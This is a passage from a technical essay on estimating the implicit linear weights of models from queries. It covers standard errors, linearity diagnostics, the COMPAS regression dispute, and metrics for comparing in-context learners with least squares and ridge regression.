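With d = 8, T = 200 and an R-squared of 0.99, the typical error is 2 per cent of the length of the weight vector; with an R-squared of 0.60, it is 17 per cent. Reducing the error to 1 per cent at an R-squared of 0.99 requires about 820 test inputs.

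The variance s² has to be estimated from the fit's residuals, which are smaller overall than the true errors because the weights were chosen to make them small. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by T − d, or by T − d − 1 with an intercept, corrects for this. With 16 inputs in 8 dimensions and no intercept, dividing by T instead would halve the estimate.

### When the formula is too low

The residual of a deterministic model depends on the input, unlike independent noise. For standard normal inputs and large T, the true squared error approaches E[r(x)²‖x‖²]/T, while the formula approaches d·E[r(x)²]/T. The formula is too low by the ratio

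$$\frac{E[r(x)^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2]}{d\; E[r(x)^2]} .$$

If the residual is proportional to ‖x‖² − d, the model's output is a linear function plus a bowl-shaped quadratic term. For standard normal inputs, ‖x‖² has mean d, variance 2d and third central moment 8d. The numerator is then proportional to 8d + 2d² and the denominator to 2d², so the ratio is 1 + 4/d. With d = 8, the error is 1.5 times what the formula predicts, or about 0.06 s² at T = 200 instead of 0.042 s². The error is larger because the largest residuals occur at the longest inputs, which also influence the fit most.

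With a single input, the ratio can be much larger. The table gives it for several functions from the previous section.

| Model | Test inputs | True squared error divided by the value for independent noise (large T) |
|---|---|---|
| x³ | N(0, 1) | 7 |
| max(0, x) | N(0, 1) | 3 |
| sign of x | N(0, 1) | 1 |
| x³ | uniform on [−1, 1] | 1.5 |

Buja and colleagues study this ratio for general regressions. On unbounded inputs it can take any positive value. It is large when the residuals grow towards the ends of the input range, and below 1 when they are largest near the centre. Buja and colleagues expect large values to be more common, because curved functions usually depart furthest from a line at the extremes. A ratio of 1 does not imply that the model is linear, as the sign function shows.

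Test inputs with a bounded range give some protection, as the last row of the table shows. Buja and colleagues saw the same effect in data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. After they transformed each explanatory variable to be roughly uniform, the gap between the usual standard errors and the correct ones almost disappeared. However, with uniform test inputs, the weights no longer equal average gradients.

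### Standard errors

The remedy for the unreliable formula is the "sandwich" estimator, which is the formula that White proved correct for nonlinear curves. It uses the size of the residual at each test input instead of assuming that residuals are equally large everywhere:

$$\hat V = (Z^\top Z)^{-1} \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat r_i^{\,2}\, x'_i x_i'^{\top} \Big) (Z^\top Z)^{-1},$$

where r̂ᵢ is the fitted residual at test input x′ᵢ. If the fit has an intercept, Z and x′ᵢ include a constant 1. The square roots of the diagonal entries are the standard errors of the individual weights. The sum of the diagonal entries for the weights estimates the squared error of the whole vector.

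Statistical packages offer variants for small samples, labelled HC1 to HC3. HC1 multiplies the whole matrix by T divided by T minus the number of coefficients. HC2 enlarges each squared residual according to how strongly its input influences the fit. HC3 computes each input's residual from a fit that leaves that input out.

The choice of standard error formula can change conclusions. In the Los Angeles data, the sandwich standard errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the usual ones. For the share of industrial property, using the sandwich standard error lowered the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error from 2.8 to 1.5, so an effect that had seemed clear became uncertain.

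The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula and no further queries. It draws T input-output pairs with replacement from the existing T, refits the weights, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of each weight across the refits is its standard error. Buja and colleagues prove that the sandwich is the limit of this method as the size of each resample grows, and the two agreed to within 6 per cent in their data. The residual bootstrap instead keeps the inputs in place and reshuffles the residuals among them. This is wrong for a nonlinear model, because it destroys the relation between residual and input that makes the simple formula fail.

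Resampling pairs can fail when T is small. With 16 test inputs in 8 dimensions, about 1 per cent of resamples contain fewer than 8 distinct inputs and have no unique fit. *Model-free Study of Ordinary Least Squares Linear Regression* (2018) proposes a "score bootstrap" that avoids this problem by resampling the inputs' contributions to the fitting equations, without solving new equations.

The sandwich involves fourth powers of the data, so a few extreme inputs can distort it, and it is accurate only for large T. Most statisticians have to accept these weaknesses because they cannot collect more data at will, but someone who can query the model can instead draw several independent sets of test inputs, fit the weights to each set, and look at how much the weights vary.

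### Models that sample their outputs

Some models, including most language models in ordinary use, choose their outputs partly at random. The function to summarise is then the mean output for each input, and the residual contains noise as well as nonlinearity. Averaging k outputs per test input divides the noise variance by k and leaves the nonlinearity unchanged.

For the weights alone, new test inputs are a better use of queries than repeated answers. Let the noise variance be u and the total number of queries N, so that there are N/k test inputs. For large N, the squared error is roughly

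$$\frac{(s^2 + u/k)\, d}{N/k} = \frac{(k s^2 + u)\, d}{N},$$

which is smallest at k = 1. Repeated answers are worth their cost if the supply of test inputs is limited, or if the user wants to know how linear the mean answer is. Noise lowers R-squared just as nonlinearity does, and only repeated answers to the same query can separate the two.

### Averaging over contexts

A single context might be unusual, so researchers repeat the fit over many contexts. They compare the model's weights with a candidate's in each context and average the comparisons. They should not average the weights themselves, because in the standard set-up the true weight vectors come from a distribution with mean zero, so the average would be close to zero however well the model works.

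Fu and colleagues average cosines over contexts and over all context lengths from 1 to 40. Yan and colleagues use 256 contexts for each of five random seeds and 200 test inputs per context, or 256,000 queries per context length. They report results separately for each length, which is more informative than averaging over lengths because candidate algorithms differ most on short contexts. They also draw new test inputs for each context, which prevents one unlucky set from affecting all the comparisons in the same way.

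Averaging does not remove every effect of a small T. When Akyürek and colleagues compare a transformer with a linear candidate such as ridge regression, they use the candidate's true weights and fit only the transformer's. Refitting the candidate would change nothing, because it is linear. (This holds only without a penalty. With one, the candidate's outputs should go through the same penalised fit.) All the sampling error therefore comes from the transformer. If w is the candidate's weight vector, the measured squared distance is on average about

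$$\lVert b - w \rVert^2 + \frac{s^2 d}{T - d - 1},$$

with the second term larger still when the residuals grow with the length of the input. Squared errors cannot cancel, so this excess remains however many contexts go into the average.

The excess can be large enough to hide a close match between the transformer and the candidate. In 8 dimensions with standard normal weights and inputs, the output variance is about 8. If 1 per cent of it is nonlinear, s² is 0.08. With T = 16, the excess per dimension is then 0.011, even if the transformer's ideal weights equal the candidate's exactly. This is larger than the distances Akyürek and colleagues report between their transformer and least squares, which are below 0.01 per dimension. With T = 200 the excess falls to 0.0004. Where more queries are impractical, one can estimate the excess in each context by adding up the squared sandwich standard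 errors, and subtract it from the measured distance.

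## Checking whether a linear summary is adequate

Least squares returns a weight for every input, however badly a linear function describes the model. Small standard errors do not indicate a good fit, because with enough test inputs they become small even for the cube, whose best line accounts for only 60 per cent of the variance. Several checks are worth running before interpreting any coefficient, since each one passes some models that are far from linear.

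### R-squared on new test inputs

R-squared is too high when computed on the inputs used in the fit, because the residuals on those inputs are too small. Suppose a model's outputs have mean zero and behave like noise unrelated to the inputs. With 16 test inputs in 8 dimensions and no intercept, the fit still accounts for half of the outputs' mean square on average. To correct for this, one can draw new test inputs, query the model on them, and recompute R-squared with the old weights. R-squared is then one minus the ratio of the mean squared residual to the variance of the outputs. For standard normal inputs, it is about −1.14 in this example. A negative value means that a constant would predict the outputs better than the fitted function. With 200 test inputs in the original fit, R-squared is about 0.04 on those inputs and −0.04 on new ones.

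R-squared is an average, so it can be high even when the fit is poor in one region. For example, suppose a model with a single standard normal input returns x up to x = 2 and 4 − x beyond it. The linear fit has a slope of 0.95 and an R-squared of 0.98, but its slope has the wrong sign for the 2.3 per cent of inputs above 2. To find such regions, one can sort the new test inputs by each variable in turn, cut them into slices, and compare the mean squared residual across slices. R-squared within a slice is harder to interpret because it also depends on how much the output varies there. If the output's variance in a slice is a quarter of its overall variance, an R-squared of 0.96 drops to 0.84 even though the residuals are the same size.

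A high R-squared also doesn't guarantee accurate individual weights when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model is close to x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. If R-squared is 0.99 and there are 200 test inputs, the standard error is about 0.10 for each weight but only 0.014 for their sum. Another set of test inputs could easily give weights of 1.15 and 0.85 and predict just as well. The standard errors reveal this problem, as does refitting with x₁ and x₂ drawn independently of each other, but measuring R-squared on new test inputs with the same correlation does not.

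How high R-squared needs to be depends on the question. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear functions to the outputs of small neural networks and used R-squared as a "linearity score". On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92. The network predicted the real costs with an R-squared of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear regression trained on the costs and 0.67 for the linear function fitted to the network. Although the linear function missed only 8 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs, it lost all of the network's advantage over ordinary regression.

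The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is harder to explain. If both linear functions were exact least-squares fits on the same inputs, the drop would imply that most of the network's error was linear in the inputs, and that a linear correction would raise its R-squared from 0.87 to 0.98. The drop seems more likely to come from an imperfect fit, or from a difference between the inputs used for fitting and those used for testing.

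### Residual plots

A plot of the residuals against each input shows the shape of any curvature, which R-squared reduces to a single number. For the cube, the residuals follow the curve x³ − 3x. With several inputs, the points scatter because the other inputs also affect the residuals, and a smoothed average makes any bend easier to see.

These plots can miss interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent standard normal inputs. The fit gives both inputs a weight of 1, and the residual is x₁x₂. At any fixed x₁ the residual averages zero, so the smoothed line is flat, and only the wider scatter where x₁ is far from zero indicates a problem. Plotting the residual against the fitted value v = x₁ + x₂ shows the interaction, because the average residual is (v² − 2)/4, which is U-shaped. But if the product involves two other inputs,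 as in x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄, the smoothed line is flat in all of these plots.

A histogram of the residuals is even weaker evidence. Buja and colleagues cite results from Mammen (1996) implying that, with many inputs, the residuals tend to look the way the regression model assumes, for example normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the true errors. They conclude that a misspecified model may still produce satisfactory diagnostics.

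### Direct tests of linearity

Anyone who can query the model can also test the definition of linearity directly. If f is a linear function plus a constant, then for every x and z

$$f(2x) - f(0) = 2\,\big(f(x) - f(0)\big),$$

and f(x + z) − f(x) does not depend on x. For a deterministic model, a single violation larger than rounding error proves that the model is not exactly linear. The cube fails the doubling test at x = 1, where the left side is 8 and the right side is 2.

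The function max(0, x) passes the doubling test at every x, because doubling the input doubles the output on both sides of the kink. Any neural network built only from this function and matrix multiplications, without added constants, also passes, however many layers it has. The shift test detects the kink, because adding 1 to the input changes the output by 0 at x = −2 and by 1 at x = 2. But the test has to include shifts in many directions, because the model x₁ + x₂² passes if the shift z changes only x₁.

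Both tests also move the model away from its usual inputs. If x and z are standard normal, 2x has four times the usual variance and x + z has twice, so a failure may reflect poor extrapolation. A variant avoids this by using the fact that (x + z)/√2 is again standard normal. With m for the model's average output, a linear model satisfies

$$f\!\left(\frac{x+z}{\sqrt2}\right) - m = \frac{\big(f(x)-m\big) + \big(f(z)-m\big)}{\sqrt2} .$$

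The average squared difference between the two sides always lies between 0.59 and 2 times the variance of the residual from the best linear fit. Dividing it by the variance of the output therefore gives a rough estimate of one minus R-squared without fitting any weights. This is useful when there are fewer queries available than input dimensions.

No finite set of queries can prove that a model is linear everywhere. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes simple stand-ins that match a model's outputs on sampled data from "faithful surrogates", which must match them at every point of a stated domain. Enforcing that match requires access to the model's structure, and how hard it is depends heavily on the type of model.

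### Refitting on a second input distribution

If the fitted weights change when the input distribution changes, the predictor is nonlinear. *Models as Approximations II* gives a way to check this without new queries. The analyst refits the linear function several times, each time giving more weight to the data near a different value of one input. If a coefficient changes across these fits, no single value holds for all inputs. Some change will occur by chance, so *maars* (2021), which describes a software package for this kind of analysis, plots how the coefficient changes in each of 300 bootstrap resamples of the data. With two independent sets of test inputs, one can instead divide the difference between a weight's two estimates by the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

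Some choices of second distribution fail to reveal nonlinearity. For max(0, x), the slope is 0.5 on every normal distribution centred at zero, so changing only the spread has no effect. Moving the centre to 1, with the variance kept at 1, raises the slope to 0.84. Changing the centre and spread together can also hide the nonlinearity. For example, the slope for x³ is about 3 on both N(0, 1) and N(1, 0.01). It is therefore best to change the centre and the spread separately.

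Weights that stay the same across two familiar distributions may still fail on unfamiliar data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified a network's internal computation, ran the simplified version, and compared its predictions with the original's.

For the main task, two-layer transformers learned from 200,000 sequences to predict closing brackets. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. One simplification kept only the four directions, out of 32, in which the vectors used to compute attention vary most. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. Another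 simplification made each position attend to a single earlier position. This version matched the original on new patterns, but did slightly better on deeper nesting, where the original was about 75 per cent accurate. A simplified model can therefore make the original look either worse or better at handling new data than it is.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though not on more deeply nested Java. In one model, simplifying a single attention component cut agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and to as low as 61 per cent in the other languages.

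These experiments simplified internal vectors rather than fitting linear functions to outputs, and the models were tiny even for the time. But the explanation that Friedman and colleagues suggest also applies to linear summaries. A simplification that keeps whatever accounts for most of the variance on familiar data may discard a feature that varies little there but matters a lot on other data. A linear fit with a high R-squared can leave the same kind of feature in its residual.

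Eshbaugh later tested linear stand-ins directly on new data, using a network that predicts California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network on homes in the middle 80 per cent of the income distribution. R-squared between the linear function and the network was about 0.65 in that group and in the top 10 per cent, but only 0.29 in the bottom 10 per cent. A linear function can follow a model closely without predicting real outcomes well, or the reverse, and both can change with the inputs. The linear function's typical price error exceeded the network's by 0.13 in the bottom group, where R-squared was lowest, and by 0.20 in the middle group. In the top group its error was 0.09 lower than the network's, although R-squared was about the same as in the middle group.

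### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Outsiders cannot query it, so they have had to study it by regression on real defendants' scores. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the methods behind the news organisation's 2016 investigation. Its reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial.

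For 6,172 of these defendants, they fitted a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of an outcome as a linear function of the inputs. The outcome was a medium or high score (5 or more out of 10). The inputs were sex, race, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, whether the person reoffended within two years, and age in three groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. They fitted a second regression to the separate score for violent reoffending, using 4,020 defendants. The table gives the main coefficients, with standard errors in brackets, and a later replication by critics of the analysis.

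| Input | General score | Violent score | Replication, general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.308 (0.076) | 3.146 (0.115) | 1.445 (0.071) |
| Over 45 | −1.356 (0.099) | −1.742 (0.184) | −1.489 (0.130) |
| Black | 0.477 (0.069) | 0.659 (0.108) | 0.521 (0.073) |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 (0.011) | 0.138 (0.012) | 0.155 (0.007) |

ProPublica concluded that, with the other inputs held fixed, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white ones to get a higher general score and 77 per cent more likely to get a higher violent score. These percentages are for men aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who were charged with a felony and did not reoffend. For them, the coefficient of 0.477 raises the probability of a higher general score from 18 to 26 per cent. For otherwise similar men under 25 who did reoffend, it raises the probability from 61 to 72 per cent, an increase of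 only 17 per cent.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, objected that the regressions were "misspecified". ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that they were meant to find out whether race was related to high scores after adjusting for the other factors, not to predict who would reoffend.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, made a more specific objection about age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violent score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, and subscales for matters such as past violence and education. To test this equation, Rudin and her colleagues looked at the lowest raw score at each age. They assumed that the person with that score was first arrested at their current age and has the minimum on every subscale, so these people differ only in age. Under the published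 equation, their scores should lie on a straight line when plotted against age.

Both scores fall with age along a curve that is steeper at younger ages. The general score, fitted to 100 people, falls by 0.056 raw points per year up to age 33, by 0.033 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violent score, fitted to 92 people, falls by 0.205 per year up to about 22 and by only 0.026 after 48.

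Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) wrote in a preprint of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that ProPublica "assumed linearity in age". The journal version correctly states that the regression treats age as having no effect within each of the three age groups. This is a poor approximation for young people, because the fitted curve for the violent score falls by about 1.0 points between ages 18 and 25, more than the standard deviation of the scores (0.86).

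Using the wrong shape for the effect of age in the regression can change the coefficient for race, because age and race are correlated. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants are also younger within an age group, their scores will be higher for that reason alone, and the regression will attribute the difference to race.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the raw scores and used four methods to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race lowered the typical error by only 2 to 3 per cent. A linear model's error on the general score, for example, fell from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

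That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. The drop in squared error for the linear model is 0.573² − 0.562² ≈ 0.0125. If this came from a difference between two groups of equal size, the difference would be 2√0.0125 ≈ 0.22 points, as much as four years of age on the steepest part of the general curve. A coefficient can therefore matter even when it reduces prediction error only slightly. The comparison also does not show how much ProPublica's 0.477 would change if the regression used the right curve for age. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that adding such a curve could reduce the problem, but they regard the secrecy of the formula as the larger issue.

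Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, had already analysed the violent scores of the same 4,020 defendants with a separate coefficient for each year of age. Separate coefficients can follow any curve, although Rudin and colleagues dismiss the analysis for using only linear models. Age alone accounted for 57 per cent of the variance, and all the available factors together for 72 per cent. Race added no more than 5 percentage points once the regression included all the other factors. Average scores fell most steeply between 18 and 30, which is consistent with the curve from the lowest scores. Stevenson and Slobogin warn that age may partly stand in for inputs missing from the data, such as employment.

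Missing inputs also affect the coefficient for race. Race does not appear in the published equation, but Rudin and colleagues expect it to be strongly correlated with the 12 questionnaire items on work and education, none of which are in the data. Even with the right curve for age, a regression could therefore give race a large coefficient when COMPAS does not use race as an input.

Two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied that the guide's equation was an informal description that left out transformations of the variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this to suggest that the score may indeed depend nonlinearly on age. Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. When Rudin and colleagues redid part of their analysis with arrests, they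 found a somewhat clearer relation between the score and criminal history, which weakens their earlier finding that the score hardly depends on it. Alexandra Chouldechova's commentary, *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, questioned whether a simple formula makes bias easier to detect.

There is good evidence that the COMPAS score depends nonlinearly on age, which makes ProPublica's coefficient an unreliable measure of how COMPAS treats race. This evidence does not show that the true figure is near zero. Anyone with query access could change one questionnaire answer at a time and see how the score changes.

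### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation of a model as a simpler surrogate estimated from a finite number of queries. To define the task fully, the researcher must state the distribution of the queries, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error. With implicit linear weights, the explanation is always a linear function and the error is always squared error. The researcher chooses the query distribution, and readers cannot infer it from the weights.

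A report of implicit linear weights should therefore always give the weights, their standard errors, R-squared on new test inputs, and the input distribution. For the house-price model, this might read: "Floor area adds 2,100 dollars per square metre (standard error 60), with R-squared 0.94 on 500 new test inputs; we drew all test inputs from the houses sold in the city last year." If a weight changes on a second distribution, the report should give both sets of results.

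## Comparing the weights with those of known algorithms

To find out which algorithm a model resembles, researchers can run each candidate on the same contexts as the model and measure how far apart the results are. They use several measures, and which candidate is closest can depend on the measure used.

### Four measures of agreement

Let A and B be two predictors, such as a transformer and ridge regression, and write A(C, x) for A's prediction on the query x after the context C. Akyürek and colleagues use two measures. The squared prediction difference (SPD) compares outputs:

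$$\mathrm{SPD}(A, B) = E_{C,x}\big[(A(C,x) - B(C,x))^2\big].$$

The implicit linear weight difference (ILWD) compares the fitted weights, and also averages over the draw of test inputs:

$$\mathrm{ILWD}(A, B) = E\big[\lVert \hat w_A(C) - \hat w_B(C) \rVert^2\big].$$

In their plots they divide both by the number of dimensions d, which gives the values a natural scale. If the true weights are standard normal, their squared length averages d, so on a long noiseless context the normalised gap between least squares and a predictor that always answers zero averages 1. With n examples, fewer than d, the minimum-norm weights have an average squared length of only n, so the gap averages n/d. In 8 dimensions, a distance of 0.01 is 1 per cent of the gap on a long context but 8 per cent after a single example.

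Fu and colleagues use cosines instead. The cosine of the angle between two vectors, cos(u, v) = u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖), is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Weight similarity (SimW) averages it over context lengths, with Cₜ for the first t examples:

$$\mathrm{SimW}(A, B) = E\Big[\frac1n \sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos\big(\hat w_A(C_t), \hat w_B(C_t)\big)\Big].$$

Their similarity of errors (SimE) applies the cosine to prediction errors. Each predictor goes through a sequence of n + 1 pairs and predicts every label after the first from the pairs before it:

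$$e_A = \big(A(C_1, x_2) - y_2, \;\dots,\; A(C_n, x_{n+1}) - y_{n+1}\big), \qquad \mathrm{SimE}(A, B) = E\big[\cos(e_A, e_B)\big].$$

SimE can be well above zero for predictors that have little in common. On a short context, every predictor misses the part of the label that the examples do not determine, so the errors are correlated. With 20 dimensions, 40 examples and no noise, the SimE between least squares and a predictor that always predicts zero is about 0.5. If the labels are noisy, the noise in each target label also enters both error vectors. SimE does not necessarily rise, because least squares also fits the noise in its context, which makes its errors larger. The noise in the target labels cancels in SPD, because the difference between two errors is the difference between two predictions.

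On noiseless data, SimE with least squares also depends almost entirely on short contexts, because least squares makes no error once there are as many examples as dimensions. In the example with 20 dimensions, only the first 19 of the 40 entries can contribute to the inner product.

### How SPD and ILWD are related

Fix a context and write each predictor as its best linear part plus a residual, A(C, x) = w₁·x + r₁(x) and B(C, x) = w₂·x + r₂(x). The difference between the predictions is then

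$$(w_1 - w_2)\cdot x + \big(r_1(x) - r_2(x)\big).$$

Squaring this and averaging over x gives a cross term, 2(w₁ − w₂)·E[x(r₁(x) − r₂(x))]. It is zero, because the least-squares conditions make E[x r(x)] zero for each residual. What remains is

$$\mathrm{SPD} = (w_1 - w_2)^\top E[xx^\top]\,(w_1 - w_2) + E\big[(r_1(x) - r_2(x))^2\big].$$

Averaging both sides over contexts gives the overall SPD. (If the fits include intercepts, Cov(x) replaces E[xxᵀ], and the squared difference between the two mean outputs becomes a third term.)

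For standard normal inputs, E[xxᵀ] is the identity matrix, so the first term is the squared distance between the weights. Two linear predictors have no residuals, so their SPD equals their ILWD. On such inputs, a nonlinear model's SPD from a linear candidate is always larger than its ILWD, and the difference is the mean square of the model's residual (its variance, if the residual has zero mean). This difference is the same for every linear candidate, so SPD and ILWD rank the candidates identically. If a measured ILWD exceeds the SPD, the cause is probably sampling error from too few test inputs.

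The residual term can be large even if the weights agree perfectly. For example, adding 0.5(‖x‖² − 8) to the output of a linear predictor in 8 dimensions does not change its weights on standard normal inputs, because the added term is uncorrelated with every input. ILWD between the two predictors is therefore 0. But ‖x‖² has variance 16, so SPD is 0.25 × 16 = 4, half the variance of a typical linear predictor in this setting.

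The matrix E[xxᵀ] matters when the inputs have unequal variances. If two linear predictors differ by 1 in the weight on an input with mean zero and variance 0.01, ILWD is 1 but SPD is only 0.01, because the predictors give nearly the same outputs despite the large difference in weight. In the ill-conditioned experiments of Fu and colleagues, half of the directions have variance 100, so a weight gap of 0.1 along one of them adds only 0.01 to ILWD but 1 to SPD.

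### A worked comparison

Suppose the context contains two examples, x = (1, 0) with label 1 and x = (1, 1) with label 3. Then

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top y = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Least squares fits both examples exactly with weights (1, 2). Ridge regression with λ = 1 adds 1 to each diagonal entry before inverting, which gives (1, 1). One gradient step from zero on the summed squared error, with step size α, gives 2αXᵀy, or (0.8, 0.6) for α = 0.1. (In the convention used earlier, which halves and averages the squared error, the same step has η = 0.4.)

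The table compares each pair of algorithms. All three algorithms are linear, so the second column gives each pair's ILWD on this context for any test inputs, and also its SPD on standard normal inputs. The last column gives the SPD when the second input has variance 0.01 instead of 1.

| Pair | Squared weight distance | Cosine | SPD, second input with variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares and ridge | 1.00 | 0.949 | 0.010 |
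| Least squares and gradient step | 2.00 | 0.894 | 0.060 |
| Ridge and gradient step | 0.20 | 0.990 | 0.042 |

Ridge regression is closest to the gradient step by weight distance and by cosine. It is closest to least squares in the last column, because those two differ only in the second weight, which hardly affects the predictions there. Both rankings are correct. SPD on realistic houses measures whether two algorithms would predict similar house prices, while the weight distance compares their coefficients and is best computed with the inputs in comparable units.

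All three cosines are close to 1, although the gradient step's weight vector is less than half as long as that of least squares. One gradient step typically has a high cosine with least squares. For standard normal inputs and noiseless labels in 20 dimensions, its average cosine with minimum-norm least squares is roughly 0.8 after 10 examples, 0.7 after 20 and 0.8 after 40, whatever the step size. A SimW of 0.8 between a transformer and least squares would therefore be no better than a weak baseline's score. Yan and colleagues include a different control, a transformer with random parameters, whose SimW stays near zero. This control shows that training produced the similarity, but a score above zero does not distinguish one algorithm from another.

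### What the cosine misses

Now suppose the context contains only x = (1, 2) with label 5. Minimum-norm least squares, ridge regression and the gradient step all return a multiple of x:

$$w_{\text{MN}} = \frac{y}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x, \qquad w_\lambda = \frac{y}{\lVert x\rVert^2 + \lambda}\,x, \qquad w_1 = 2\alpha y\,x.$$

| Algorithm | Weights | Prediction for (1, 2) | Squared distance from least squares | Cosine with least squares |
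|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm least squares | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (0.83, 1.67) | 4.17 | 0.14 | 1 |
| One gradient step, α = 0.05 | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1 |

SimW is 1 for every pair, even though the gradient step predicts half the correct label. Fu and colleagues start their SimW average at t = 1, so one of its terms is always 1 when they compare such algorithms with one another.

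The same problem arises with more than one example. Along each principal direction of XᵀX, ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the least-squares weight, where s is the eigenvalue for that direction. If all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal, ridge regression shortens the weight vector without changing its direction. The eigenvalues are exactly equal when the example inputs are perpendicular and equally long, and approximately equal on long contexts with standard normal inputs. The cosine is therefore poor at detecting uniform shrinkage, which is much of the difference between ridge regression and least squares.

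Fu and colleagues prefer cosines because errors are usually small and because the directions of the weight vectors are meaningful. They add that Euclidean distance leads to the same observations in their experiments. The first reason holds for SimE, because two nearly perfect predictors have tiny errors and any distance between those errors looks negligible. It does not apply to weight vectors, which have a typical length of about 4.5 in their 20-dimensional problems. The second reason justifies reporting the direction, but not leaving out the length. Reporting the ratio of the two lengths next to SimW would add the missing length information without extra queries.

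A cosine is also undefined if either weight vector is zero, as a model's is when its output has no linear trend. Unlike a distance, a cosine goes down when the fitted weights are noisy. With 8 dimensions, 200 standard normal test inputs and an R-squared of 0.60, a model whose ideal weights match the candidate's exactly would have a cosine of only about 0.99.

### Contexts on which the candidates disagree

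No measure can separate algorithms that give nearly the same answers. If the two examples in the worked comparison each appear 20 times, ridge regression returns (1.04, 1.87), and the squared distance between its weights and those of least squares falls from 1 to 0.02. On long noiseless contexts, least squares reproduces the true weights. The SPD between a transformer and least squares is then the transformer's prediction error, so any accurate predictor would score well, whatever its algorithm.

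Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) faced a similar difficulty in vision research, where many neural networks recognise ordinary images almost perfectly and so are hard to rank as models of human sight. In *Controversial stimuli*, they generated images that two networks classified differently, such as a shape that one classified as a 7 and the other as a 3. They showed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones to 30 people. A person's answer can match at most one of the two networks, so it is evidence against at least one of them and possibly both. None of the networks fully explained the human judgements.

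For regression, the fraction s/(s + λ) shows which contexts to look for. Ridge regression and least squares differ most along directions in which the example inputs vary only slightly, where s is positive but smaller than λ. If the second example in the worked comparison is changed to (1, 0.1) with label 1.2, the two inputs are almost parallel and the labels still fit the weights (1, 2). Least squares still returns (1, 2), but ridge regression returns (0.73, 0.05). The squared distance between the two weight vectors rises from 1 to 3.9, and their cosine falls from 0.95 to 0.50.

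Changing the scale of the inputs separates other pairs of algorithms. If both original inputs are twice as long and the labels still follow the weights (1, 2), ridge regression moves to (1.10, 1.52), closer to least squares, while the gradient step overshoots to (3.2, 2.4). Doubling only the labels wouldn't distinguish the three algorithms, because all of them would double their weights. But if the model's weights didn't double, we would know that it follows none of them.

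Candidates with adjustable settings are harder to tell apart. With α = 0.1 instead of 0.05, the gradient step on the single example (1, 2) gives exactly the least-squares weights, so a researcher who tunes α could not distinguish the two on that context. Statisticians have a criterion for such cases called T-optimality, which Atkinson and Fedorov proposed in 1975, according to *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013). It fixes one regression model, adjusts the other's parameters to bring it as close as possible, and chooses the inputs that make the remaining gap largest. In the two-example comparison, a step size of 0.2 brings the weights closest to least squares. It gives (1.6, 1.2) and reduces the squared distance from 2 to 1, so that context still separates the two algorithms. Requiring one step size for all contexts also helps, because a step of 0.1 matches least squares on (1,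 2) but not on (2, 4) with label 10, where it gives (4, 8).

Ridge regression gets arbitrarily close to least squares as λ goes to zero, so no context separates the two if λ is free. One has to fix λ in advance, for example from the noise in the training data.

The true weights behind the labels also matter. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a finite set of weight vectors and compared their predictions, on training tasks and new ones, with those of two algorithms. Ridge regression is optimal if the true weights are drawn from a normal distribution. dMMSE, which averages the training weight vectors with more weight on those that fit the context well, is optimal if the true weights always come from the training set. Both algorithms are linear in the query, so their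 SPD equals their ILWD on the standard normal inputs used in that work. They differ sharply when there are few training vectors but converge as the set grows, and a close match to one then becomes a close match to both.

### Staying within the training distribution

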